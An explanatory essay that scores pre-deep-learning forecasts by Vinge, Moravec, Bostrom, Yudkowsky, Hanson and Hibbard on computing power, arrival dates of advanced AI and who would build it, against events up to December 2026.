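# What forecasts of AI safety policy made before deep learning got right and wrong

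## Who wrote about AI policy before deep learning, and how can their forecasts be scored?

Between about 1995 and 2012, a small group of people wrote about what they expected from advanced artificial intelligence and what governments and researchers should do about it. They argued over how soon machines would outthink people, who would build such machines, whether laws could restrain the builders, and whether countries would race each other. Much of this debate took place on mailing lists, years before the technology existed. By December 2026, events had settled much of the debate.

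Many of these writers were transhumanists, who hold that humanity should use technology to exceed its present limits, including those on intelligence and lifespan. Their central idea was superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965 how one might arise. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers used "foom" for a sudden explosion confined to one system. They used "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it "hard" if it takes hours to weeks and "soft" if it takes years or decades.

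### The writers and where they wrote

The precursor is a talk by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity and, unusually for this literature, gave dates for it: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He also thought that government bans on the technology would fail, as would engineers' attempts to confine it.

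The software of the day showed little sign of any of this. Vinge could cite programs for symbolic mathematics, computer-aided design, and chess programs that beat almost all human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011. Each of these systems did one kind of task. Nobody had a program that could discuss any subject, and researchers disagreed about what sort of program to build.

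Vinge's ideas found an audience among the Extropians. Max More, a British philosophy student in California, and Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Their email list opened in 1991. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Nick Bostrom wrote that the list was perhaps the most important thing the institute did, and named the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg among its more thoughtful regulars. In *Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky described the list's favourite topics as spectacular technology, intricate "anarchocapitalistic ethics" and policy in the remote future. Members complained that they rarely discussed what to do now.

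Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he started his own mailing list, SL4, in February 2000. The name is short for "shock level four". In *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky explained that a person's shock level measures which future technologies no longer shock them. Someone at level two, for example, can think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". The list was for level four, the top of the scale. One early member recalls in a memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that the big subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Members argued about whether AGI would be dangerous if nobody took special care, and Yudkowsky said it would be.

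In July of the same year Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay good for people as it grows more capable. The institute meant to build a superintelligence itself, so it had an obvious reason to dislike rules against building one. In January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had just sold its annual conference to Singularity University and wanted to avoid confusion between the two brands.

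Bostrom, a philosopher whose papers on threats to human survival go back to 2002, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recounts that the ethics of human enhancement took up much of the first few years. AI safety became a major focus only around 2010, when a chapter Bostrom was writing on AI outgrew the book it was meant for. The institute also helped to start the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, where Hanson, one of its research associates, debated foom with Yudkowsky in 2008.

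Others belonged to the circle more loosely:

- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, sat on the Extropians' board and estimated when computers would match the brain.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, extended the growth curves of computing in much the same way.
- Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, directed research at the Singularity Institute from 2007 to 2010.
- Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, was the institute's most persistent critic on regulation.
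- James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, turned the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in the late 1990s, into a working organisation.

The cut-off is 2012 because deep learning, the training of large, many-layered neural networks on data, is usually dated from AlexNet, an image-recognition program of that year. AlexNet's programmers ran their code on graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network in a week than was possible before. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective review of the 2008 debate, argues that no new algorithm made the difference. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power that developers used for training doubled about every six months. Forecasters writing after 2012 could extrapolate from the method that was succeeding, whereas earlier forecasters had to guess what that method would be.

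Laws have since begun to use compute too, by setting compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which legal duties apply. These duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and often include publishing a safety framework, an account of how the company will test for and limit severe risks.

### How their politics differed

Most Extropians distrusted the state. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) reports a poll of their mailing list from early 2002 in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist. More than 80% were male and more than half were under 30. Some Extropians thought politics was irrelevant. When Moravec was asked about the social consequences of robots overtaking people, he answered that people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

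Hughes was on the left of the movement and wanted democratic government to make new technology safe and distribute it fairly. The libertarian magazine *Reason* reviewed his book *Citizen Cyborg* under the title *Trans-Human Expressway* and found it "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded". Hibbard (2003) made a related case about AI in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. He accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics and trusting too much in researchers' good intentions, and argued that only a public movement driving government regulation could make corporations and governments build AI in everyone's interest.

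These loyalties make the forecasts harder to score. When a libertarian predicts that regulation will fail, or a social democrat predicts that it will work, the prediction is also what their political allies like to hear. The few forecasts that go against their authors' politics deserve a little extra credit.

The two wings disagreed about regulation but hardly at all about relinquishment, a decision by society not to develop a technology. The World Transhumanist Association's founding declaration, which was much less libertarian than the movement's other manifesto, still held that people were more likely to benefit from new technology by embracing it than by banning it. Hughes wanted regulation partly to prevent a ban.

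### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and recommendations

The old texts mix three kinds of statement, often in a single paragraph. One is a plain forecast of what will happen, such as Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. It can turn out wrong even if no one does anything.

A conditional forecast is about what will happen if someone takes a certain step. The standard example is "If AI is banned, rogue states will lead". Vinge's version was that a law against the technology merely assures that someone else gets it first. Nobody can check such a claim directly until a government passes the law. The history of other technologies, or of partial restrictions on AI, is some evidence, but it is easy to give it too much weight. Other conditions are more likely to be met. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* summarises a 2012 suggestion by Goertzel and Joel Pitt that governments might not regulate until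 an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to the public. They feared that too little time might then remain to negotiate a treaty.

One can score a policy recommendation by checking its premises, since the recommendation itself cannot come true or false. The legal scholar John McGinnis advised the American government in 2010 to fund safe AGI projects and leave the rest alone. One reason was the factual claim that researchers could develop AGI in a garage, where no inspector would find them, while nuclear weapons need large and visible plants. Hughes (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, urged transhumanists to "anticipate the calls for complete prohibition and propose moderate regulations". That advice assumes that calls for prohibition will come, and that moderate rules will both answer them and reduce the danger. One can check each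 assumption separately.

McGinnis proposed a form of selective support, which means speeding up the technology or project one prefers instead of restricting the others. The Singularity Institute already favored this approach. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the institute's long design document and included a table of contents that marks selective support with a plus sign and both regulation and relinquishment with minus signs.

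Five grades cover all three kinds of statement. The date of judgement is December 2026.

| Grade | For a forecast | For a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened, by the stated date if there was one | The premises held and, if anyone tried it, the intended result followed |
| Partly borne out | A substantial part happened and a substantial part did not | Some premises held and others failed, or the trial had mixed results |
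| Wrong | The date passed without the event, or the opposite happened | A premise on which the advice depended failed, or the trial went badly |
| Untested | The condition never arose, or time has not run out | The premises are still open and nobody has tried it |
| Too vague to score | Fair readers could agree on the events and still disagree about whether the forecast came true | The advice names no action that an observer could recognise |

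If nobody tried a recommendation, its grade depends only on its premises. A good grade is then a weaker kind of success, because a plan can have good premises and still be bad.

The forecast in Good's 1965 paper is easy to score because it has an event, a deadline and a rough probability. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong.

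### Whose believer would have been more surprised?

A grade applies to one forecast at a time. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* uses a different method to compare two forecasters, based on who would have been more surprised by later events: a reader who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 or one who believed Hanson.

Forecasts that give probabilities can be compared with arithmetic. Suppose A gives an event an 80% chance, B gives it 30%, and it happens. Dividing 80 by 30 gives about 2.7, so the result favours A by 2.7 to 1. A reader who trusted the two equally beforehand should now put about 73% on A being the better guide. If the event doesn't happen, the result favours B by 3.5 to 1, because B gave that outcome a 70% chance and A gave it 20%.

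Ratios from separate events multiply only if the forecasts are independent. In that case, a second hit with the same ratio would put A ahead by about 7 to 1. If A derived both forecasts from a single assumption about cheap computing, the second hit adds little evidence.

This test heavily penalises overconfidence. If A had said 99% and been wrong, the result would favour B by 70 to 1. When two forecasts nearly agree, the outcome shows almost nothing about which forecaster is better. Hanson thought that emulations, scanned human brains running on computers, were marginally more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI than after it. Yudkowsky expected AI first. AI is clearly ahead, but the review gives Yudkowsky only a little credit because both men had stressed how unsure they were.

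The test also needs a competing forecast. Hardly anyone in the circle predicted relinquishment, so even a correct forecast that nobody would give up AI does little to distinguish one member from another.

### Missing numbers, and other ways to get the score wrong

Most of these texts give no probabilities, probably because they are mailing-list posts, manifestos and design documents, written to persuade or recruit, and nobody expected them to be checked twenty years later. Some writers also thought that giving numbers would be false precision. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said of the timing of AI, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

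A scorer therefore has to turn words into numbers, and the choice of number can greatly change the score. Suppose an author wrote "I expect X" and a rival gave X a 30% chance. If "expect" means 70%, a failure of X counts against the author by 2.3 to 1. If it means 95%, the same failure counts by 14 to 1. It is therefore safer to report whether the outcome counts for or against the author, and whether by a little or a lot, than to print a ratio based on a probability the author never stated.

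Vague wording can also make a forecast impossible to score. Respondents to the Extropian poll of 2002 also gave a year for "the next major breakthrough or shakeup that will radically reshape the future of humanity", and their average was 2017. A reader could count this as correct because researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year, or as wrong because daily life in 2017 looked much like daily life in 2016. Vague recommendations are hard to score for the same reason, and the LessWrong summary notes that several authors who wanted AI regulation were vague about the details.

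Hindsight affects authors as well as readers, so a forecast can be graded only on its dated text, not on the author's later account of it. Years after the debate, Yudkowsky recalled having argued to Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet design cars. On this view, general intelligence should come from simple designs, and GPT-3 seemed to confirm this. The reviewer searched the published debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument, though Yudkowsky may well have made it elsewhere.

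Selective quotation is the hardest of these to guard against, because the archives are so large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* presents a searchable copy of about 130,000 messages, written by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. If one message in a thousand contained a lucky guess, there would be 130 to quote. People can also be selective about the evidence they use to judge a forecast. In 2017 Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying any human games, as proof that accumulated human knowledge counts for little. Language models, which learn from an enormous share of everything people have written, are evidence for the opposite.

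The review addressed this by choosing one long document in advance and scoring every clear forecast in it, right or wrong. Its author still acknowledged that readers could reasonably conclude anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, and several commenters disputed individual judgments.

No single document covers policy in the same way, so the texts graded here come from several sources. Each is dated, the earliest being Vinge's talk, and in each a known writer or institution committed to a view about how AI would develop or what to do about it. They include both opponents and advocates of regulation, and where a text is right on one point and wrong on another within the same subject, both count. This is still a selection of prominent people. Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Hibbard take up far more of it than their share of the mailing-list messages, partly because later readers kept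 circulating their work. A typical subscriber to the Extropians list may have held different views.

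## Were the forecasts of computing power and arrival dates right?

The hardware forecasts were among the best in this literature, and they are easy to score because the forecasters published their arithmetic. The usual method was to estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs, then project the growth of computing power to find when a machine would match it.

### Moravec's retina

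Moravec (1998) began the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections.
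2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.
4. A personal computer of 1997 managed about 100 MIPS, a millionth of that. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, which would take until 2017 at one doubling a year and until 2027 at one every 18 months. Moravec forecast that cheap machines would get there in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030.

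Step three is the weak one because it assumes that brain tissue does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec used chess as a check. Deep Blue, which had roughly equalled Garry Kasparov, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support.

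Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had also risen. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled putting it at 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s, by counting switching events, and at 10^13 in the 1980s, by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. Scaling by volume instead gave 10^14. The predicted date stayed at about 2030 through the last of these increases because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

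Nobody knows whether 10^14 is the right number for a brain, but the forecast about machines can be checked separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second (the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). So $1,000 bought 1.4×10^15. AI models mostly use 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, and dividing by those widths gives between 0.9×10^14 and 1.8×10^14 operations per second. Moravec's target lies inside that range, more than four years before the date he forecast.

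The forecast of cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s was right, with some caveats. The speeds given here are peak figures from specification sheets, and the figure for $1,000 represents a fraction of a $26,000 chip, which nobody can buy separately. Moravec also warned that a general-purpose computer may need ten times the resources of a specialised one, and AI chips are quite specialised. But he credited Deep Blue's specialised chips with the speed a general-purpose computer would need to play chess as well.

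### Bostrom's supercomputers

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 operations per second, as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's parts. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits. The product is 2.5×10^17, which Bostrom rounded to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5×10^12 operations per second, and he assumed speeds would double every 12 to 18 months.

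Recalculating Bostrom's dates gives slightly earlier ones. The lower bound is about 67 times the 1997 record, which takes six doublings and gives a date between 2004 and 2007. Bostrom allowed until 2008. The upper bound is about 67,000 times the record, which takes 16 doublings and gives a date between 2014 and 2022. He published a range of 2015 to 2024, probably because he worked from the unrounded figure.

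IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005. Another IBM machine, Summit, passed 10^17 in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure of 2.5×10^17 in 2020. All three dates fall inside Bostrom's ranges. Between 1997 and 2018 the speed record doubled about every 15 months, in the middle of the range he assumed.

Bostrom's method of extrapolating the trend gives a more accurate date for one milestone than IBM's own plan did. In 2000 Bostrom added a note that IBM expected to have a machine of more than 10^15 operations per second by about 2005, and Yudkowsky repeated the plan a year later. The first such machine arrived in 2008, within the range of 2007 to 2012 that Bostrom's method gives for the same target.

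He was also sensible about the method's limits. He thought Moore's law, in the loose sense of a steady doubling of computing power, probably lacked "much predictive power beyond, say, the next fifteen years". The doubling lasted a little longer than that among supercomputers and then slowed. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest machines, put China's LineShine first in June at 2.2×10^18 operations per second, only twice the 2022 record.

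Moravec's and Bostrom's forecasts should not count as two fully independent successes. Both used the figure of 10^14 and assumed steady doubling, so if one was right, the other was likely to be right too.

### The variable they left out was money

Moravec was badly wrong to expect that nobody would use supercomputers for AI. He saw that they would reach the power of a brain long before home computers did, but he asked, "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", when ordinary humans were plentiful and cheap? He thought supercomputers would go on simulating physics, and AI researchers would have to wait until a machine brain cost about $1,000.

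The opposite happened. In November 2026, only 27 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 supercomputer list were new, the fewest in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres were taking the new hardware. According to Epoch AI, the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

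Moravec's own paper contains the answer to his question. He noted that a robot's learning can be copied from one machine to another, and imagined big computers at a factory processing large training sets and distilling the results into thousands of cheaper robots. If one training run can supply any number of copies, the developer can spread its cost over all of them, so the comparison with a single human's wage was wrong.

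Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows how far off the forecasts were. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by only 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 20 months, which is slower than either Moravec or Bostrom assumed. Developers made up the difference by spending more, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, the two rates give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, which accounts for nearly all the increase in compute. About three quarters of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from spending. Training compute has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020, but it would have increased only about elevenfold if budgets had stayed flat and chips had improved at the recent rate throughout.

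In his 2000 note, Bostrom suggested tracking how much computing power $100 million would buy. That was a better measure than chip speed, but the sum was far too small. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, found that Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023.

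Moravec and Bostrom both knew that budgets mattered, because they used them to explain why AI had disappointed. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec showed that AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for three decades. Computers got cheaper, but spending on each one fell just as fast, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. He could have asked what would happen if that spending rose instead. Bostrom came closer to asking this. He wrote that AI labs might get the hardware sooner if funders came to appreciate what AI could do, and that funding would surge once AI reached human level, but the surge came before then.

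So much money was also needed because deep learning has to produce a mind before running it. Moravec and Bostrom asked how fast a computer must be to run one. The cost of producing one depends on the total number of operations in training, which is also what compute thresholds in law count. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 operations. A machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need about 160,000 years to perform that many, and one running at Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 would need about 160 years. A person computing at Bostrom's upper rate would perform about an eighth as many operations in their first twenty years. Bostrom did mention that machines might learn "in the same way a child does", but he did not include the computation for that learning in his estimate.

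### The arrival dates

Hardware dates were only ever a means of dating AI itself, and here most of the deadlines haven't passed.

Vinge's forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023 is too vague to score. If someone builds a superintelligence in 2029 from transformers and large clusters of chips, a generous reader will say the forecast was right because both existed by 2023. His forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 is easier to score. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

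Bostrom's abstract outlined "the case for believing" that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the century, so by about 2033. In 2008 he added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and he put the chance of superintelligence by then at less than 50%. Readers who had taken the abstract as a prediction could fairly feel misled. But given this clarification, if superintelligence doesn't arrive by about 2033, that would count only slightly against him and would slightly support his 2008 estimate.

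In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected machines to pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges talk to a person and a computer by text and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil later made a public bet on his prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Language models already do well in short versions of the test, but the bet requires interviews that last for hours.

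Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was unusual in publishing a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive. At the end of 2011, just before AlexNet, he put the most likely year at 2025 and the mean at 2028.

In 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass people sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It said this depended on funding, but it never came close to having such a system, and nobody else had come close by 2020. Yudkowsky had stopped giving such precise dates by the time he debated Hanson in 2008.

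| Forecaster | Forecast | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Untested |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superintelligence by about 2033 | Untested |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines match people at everything by about 2048 | Untested |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines pass the Turing test by 2029 | Untested |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | Its AI surpasses people by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
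| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025 and on average in 2028 | Untested |

Although many of the forecasts are graded "untested", they can still be compared with the rival forecast of the 1990s. Moravec reported that many veteran AI researchers scoffed at a few decades and offered "a few centuries" instead. The best AI systems of late 2026 do research-level mathematics and much of the work of professional programmers. They still fall short of superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition includes social skills, and whether they count as human-level depends on the definition. Even so, someone who believed those veteran researchers would be much more surprised by these systems than someone who believed Moravec, Kurzweil or Legg.

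Bostrom also forecast when the software would be possible. He made what he called a wild guess that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to build on them. AlexNet appeared that year, but the match was probably luck. He was right to bet on networks that learn rather than on hand-written knowledge bases, and right that such networks might need little built-in structure. But he expected the learning rule to come from the study of the brain. He thought that backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a network according to its share of the error, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. AlexNet learned by backpropagation, and so do today's language models.

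### Hardware or algorithms?

The institute's failed date came from people who thought that the right design mattered much more than the machine it ran on. This view was older than they were. Moravec remembered his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, arguing in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field only lacked a few theoretical breakthroughs. (McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.)

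Yudkowsky's version was more careful at first. In the institute's design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he described the intelligence needed to build an AI as starting far above the human level and falling slowly as computers improve. AI arrives when the required intelligence falls to the level of the best research team, so a mediocre team would need a faster computer than a genius would. By 2008 he thought a desktop computer of the day might be enough to run a human-level mind, given the right program. Such a desktop did something like 10^11 operations per second, so for him to be right, Moravec's estimate would have to be about a thousand times too high.

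Hanson thought that successes in AI tend to come when the hardware for a task gets cheap. Moravec had said much the same, citing programs that read printed text. These appeared when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-designed features. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

AlexNet, which was trained on graphics chips, fits the hardware view well. So does the decade and a half since, when the leading developers kept buying much more compute and getting better models.

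Algorithms have nevertheless improved faster than chips. According to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of almost nine comes mostly from better algorithms and training. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on consumer hardware catch up with the leading models within a year. If that continued for long enough, even a very modest computer might run a highly capable AI.

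But these figures measure how quickly developers reduce the computation needed for an existing ability. Developers usually needed a large training run to get the ability in the first place. Many of the better algorithms also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tried it on a desktop in 2008 would have seen almost no benefit and might well have dropped it. So one can't credit the algorithm and the hardware separately, because the algorithm's benefit depends partly on the hardware, and researchers need the hardware to discover that the algorithm works.

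Hanson's claim proved right, though after 2012 large budgets mattered more than low prices. Yudkowsky's claim that a desktop computer might be enough remains untested. The claim is that a suitable program exists, so failing to find one can't refute it. But it was a poor guide to what would happen, because someone who believed it in 2008 would hardly have predicted that companies would spend $10 billion a quarter on computers.

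### Does more computing power make AI safer?

Yudkowsky argued that more computing power lowers the intelligence needed to build an AI, but not the intelligence needed to make it Friendly, which he took to be a matter of design and understanding. He concluded that waiting makes things worse, because the gap between the two widens each year.

The first half of the forecast was right. Researchers got from AlexNet to today's models largely by enlarging networks whose inner workings they did not understand. They would have needed far more insight to write such a system by hand.

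But he took the point too far. He wrote that with a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, the intelligence needed to build AI might drop so low that someone could create it by accident. By Moravec's figure for the brain, supercomputers passed that mark in 2018. The largest AI data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a standard AI chip that does about 10^15 operations per second. That is about 15,000 times even Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain. Developers have often been surprised by what their models could do, but they were all trying to build capable AI, and it took skilled teams.

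The second half is harder to grade. In its favour, developers can now produce very capable systems, but scale has not enabled them to show that those systems have the goals they intended. Against it, larger models are much better at working out what people mean, which removes part of the problem as people saw it in 2001, when it seemed that programmers might have to spell out human values. Developers also use compute directly for safety, by training models on human judgements of their answers and by using some models to check others. None of this settles the matter, because a model can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, but "constant relative to computing power" is too strong. The claim as a whole was partly right.

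A less prominent passage in the same document was more accurate. Yudkowsky warned that with enough computing power, directed evolution would work as well as deliberate design for building AI, and that Friendliness would then be harder to achieve. Deep learning is a different method from evolution but shares the feature that worried him, since an automatic process searches for a network that scores well and nobody writes down the resulting goals. He also thought that if funding mattered more than the brilliance of researchers, safety would depend on how widely AI developers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Funding now matters a great deal, and developers have no such theory.

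## Did they foresee who would build advanced AI?

The cost of training also determined who could build advanced AI. Before 2012 nobody knew what that cost would be, and writers in and around the AI safety community disagreed about who would build it first. Some expected a small team of brilliant researchers, others expected wealthy organisations, and a few expected a government effort like the Manhattan Project.

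### A small team with the right ideas

The Singularity Institute meant to be the small team that built advanced AI. In a 2011 debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Yudkowsky explained how a small team could do it. He argued that whatever lets people do science can't be very complicated, because humans and chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas and split only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery. He guessed that AI researchers were missing about ten insights, each roughly as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality. A good team might find all ten and keep them secret, as trading firms do, while its AI learned the rest of human knowledge from the internet.

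Yudkowsky called this the "brain in a box in a basement" team. The "lone hacker in a basement" in his 2001 design document is a separate case, from an argument against banning AI. He argued that computers would keep getting cheaper even if most countries banned AI, putting it within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and only then of the hacker. The institute therefore expected a lone programmer to be able to build AI only later, when far more computing power was available, and did not expect one to build it first.

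The same document assumed that the leading projects would have "the brightest AI researchers". Yudkowsky thought public approval might help non-profit projects catch up with commercial ones in funding, because philanthropy depends on approval more than commercial investment does.

Hanson doubted that any small team could pull so far ahead. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better tools again. Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. A programming language with many users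 improves faster for the same reason. (Yudkowsky replied that he suspected Jane Street of using its own proprietary language. "It's not proprietary—esoteric," said a man in the audience.)

### Wealthy organisations

Hibbard agreed with Yudkowsky in 2003 that AI breakthroughs would come from individual researchers, many of whom would want AI to serve everyone. But he thought the ideas would end up with whoever had money, because researchers would publish them, develop them as employees of a wealthy organisation, or sell them to one. He also thought governments might seize the ideas and forbid publication, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s.

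Hibbard thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, and that only wealthy organisations would operate them. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers", not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He also expected these organisations, rather than their researchers, to decide what the AIs valued. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

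Both forecasts suited the people who made them, so neither man earns extra credit for going against his own side. The institute was a small team asking for donations, and Hibbard wanted regulation, which is easier to justify for large corporations than for small groups of idealists.

### A government project

The clearest argument that governments would build advanced AI came just after the cut-off. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, which he revised until 2016, Tomasik (2013) argued that AI threatens national security, so the armed forces of powerful countries would not leave it in private hands indefinitely. He expected the American military to confiscate the project from Google or Facebook at some point, if it wasn't secretly ahead already. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as examples of what the American government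 could do when it tried hard.

Tomasik described three ways private developers might escape government control. AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to anticipate, the developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country that would protect them. He also cited Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, who thought governments would probably outspend any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously.

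### The companies won

Hibbard was right. A team of only three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet. Within months they had formed a company with no products and auctioned it to Google for $44 million. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google's own employees invented and published the transformer, and other companies then built on it, which was another of Hibbard's routes. No government has seized a breakthrough of this kind.

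OpenAI is the best test of the small-team plan, because it began in 2015 as a non-profit research group that hoped to build AGI safely. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion, far more than the Singularity Institute ever had. That wasn't enough to pay for computers and staff, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft became its main backer. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has Amazon and Google as major investors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI make up most of the leading AI developers in the United States.

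Hibbard's $5 billion computer was also a good guess. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the average price of computing power in late 2025, the chips in the largest AI data centre would cost roughly $17 billion. Five billion dollars in 2003 is worth about $9 billion now, so his guess was about half that cost. Most people writing about AI in 2003 were thinking of machines a thousand or a million times cheaper than his.

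Hibbard's forecast about personal relations is harder to measure, but OpenAI does reach a very large number of people. In July, the company said it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, equal to about a seventh of the world's population, and more than 100 million paid subscriptions, including those of businesses. Many of these people use it as a search engine or a programming tool and have no close relationship with it, but others confide in it. Hibbard made the forecast before Facebook existed, when the usual fear was that an AI would invent weapons or take over factories.

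His claim about values was partly right. The companies do decide how their models should behave, and several publish long documents about it. But "profits" is an incomplete description of the values they choose. They want the models to make money, but they also train them to refuse some paying customers' requests, and researchers inside the companies help write the rules.

Hibbard was right in his overall forecast that wealthy organisations would build and own the most powerful AI. He said less about slightly weaker AI. A $5,000 desktop can now run the kind of AI that only a wealthy organisation had about a year earlier.

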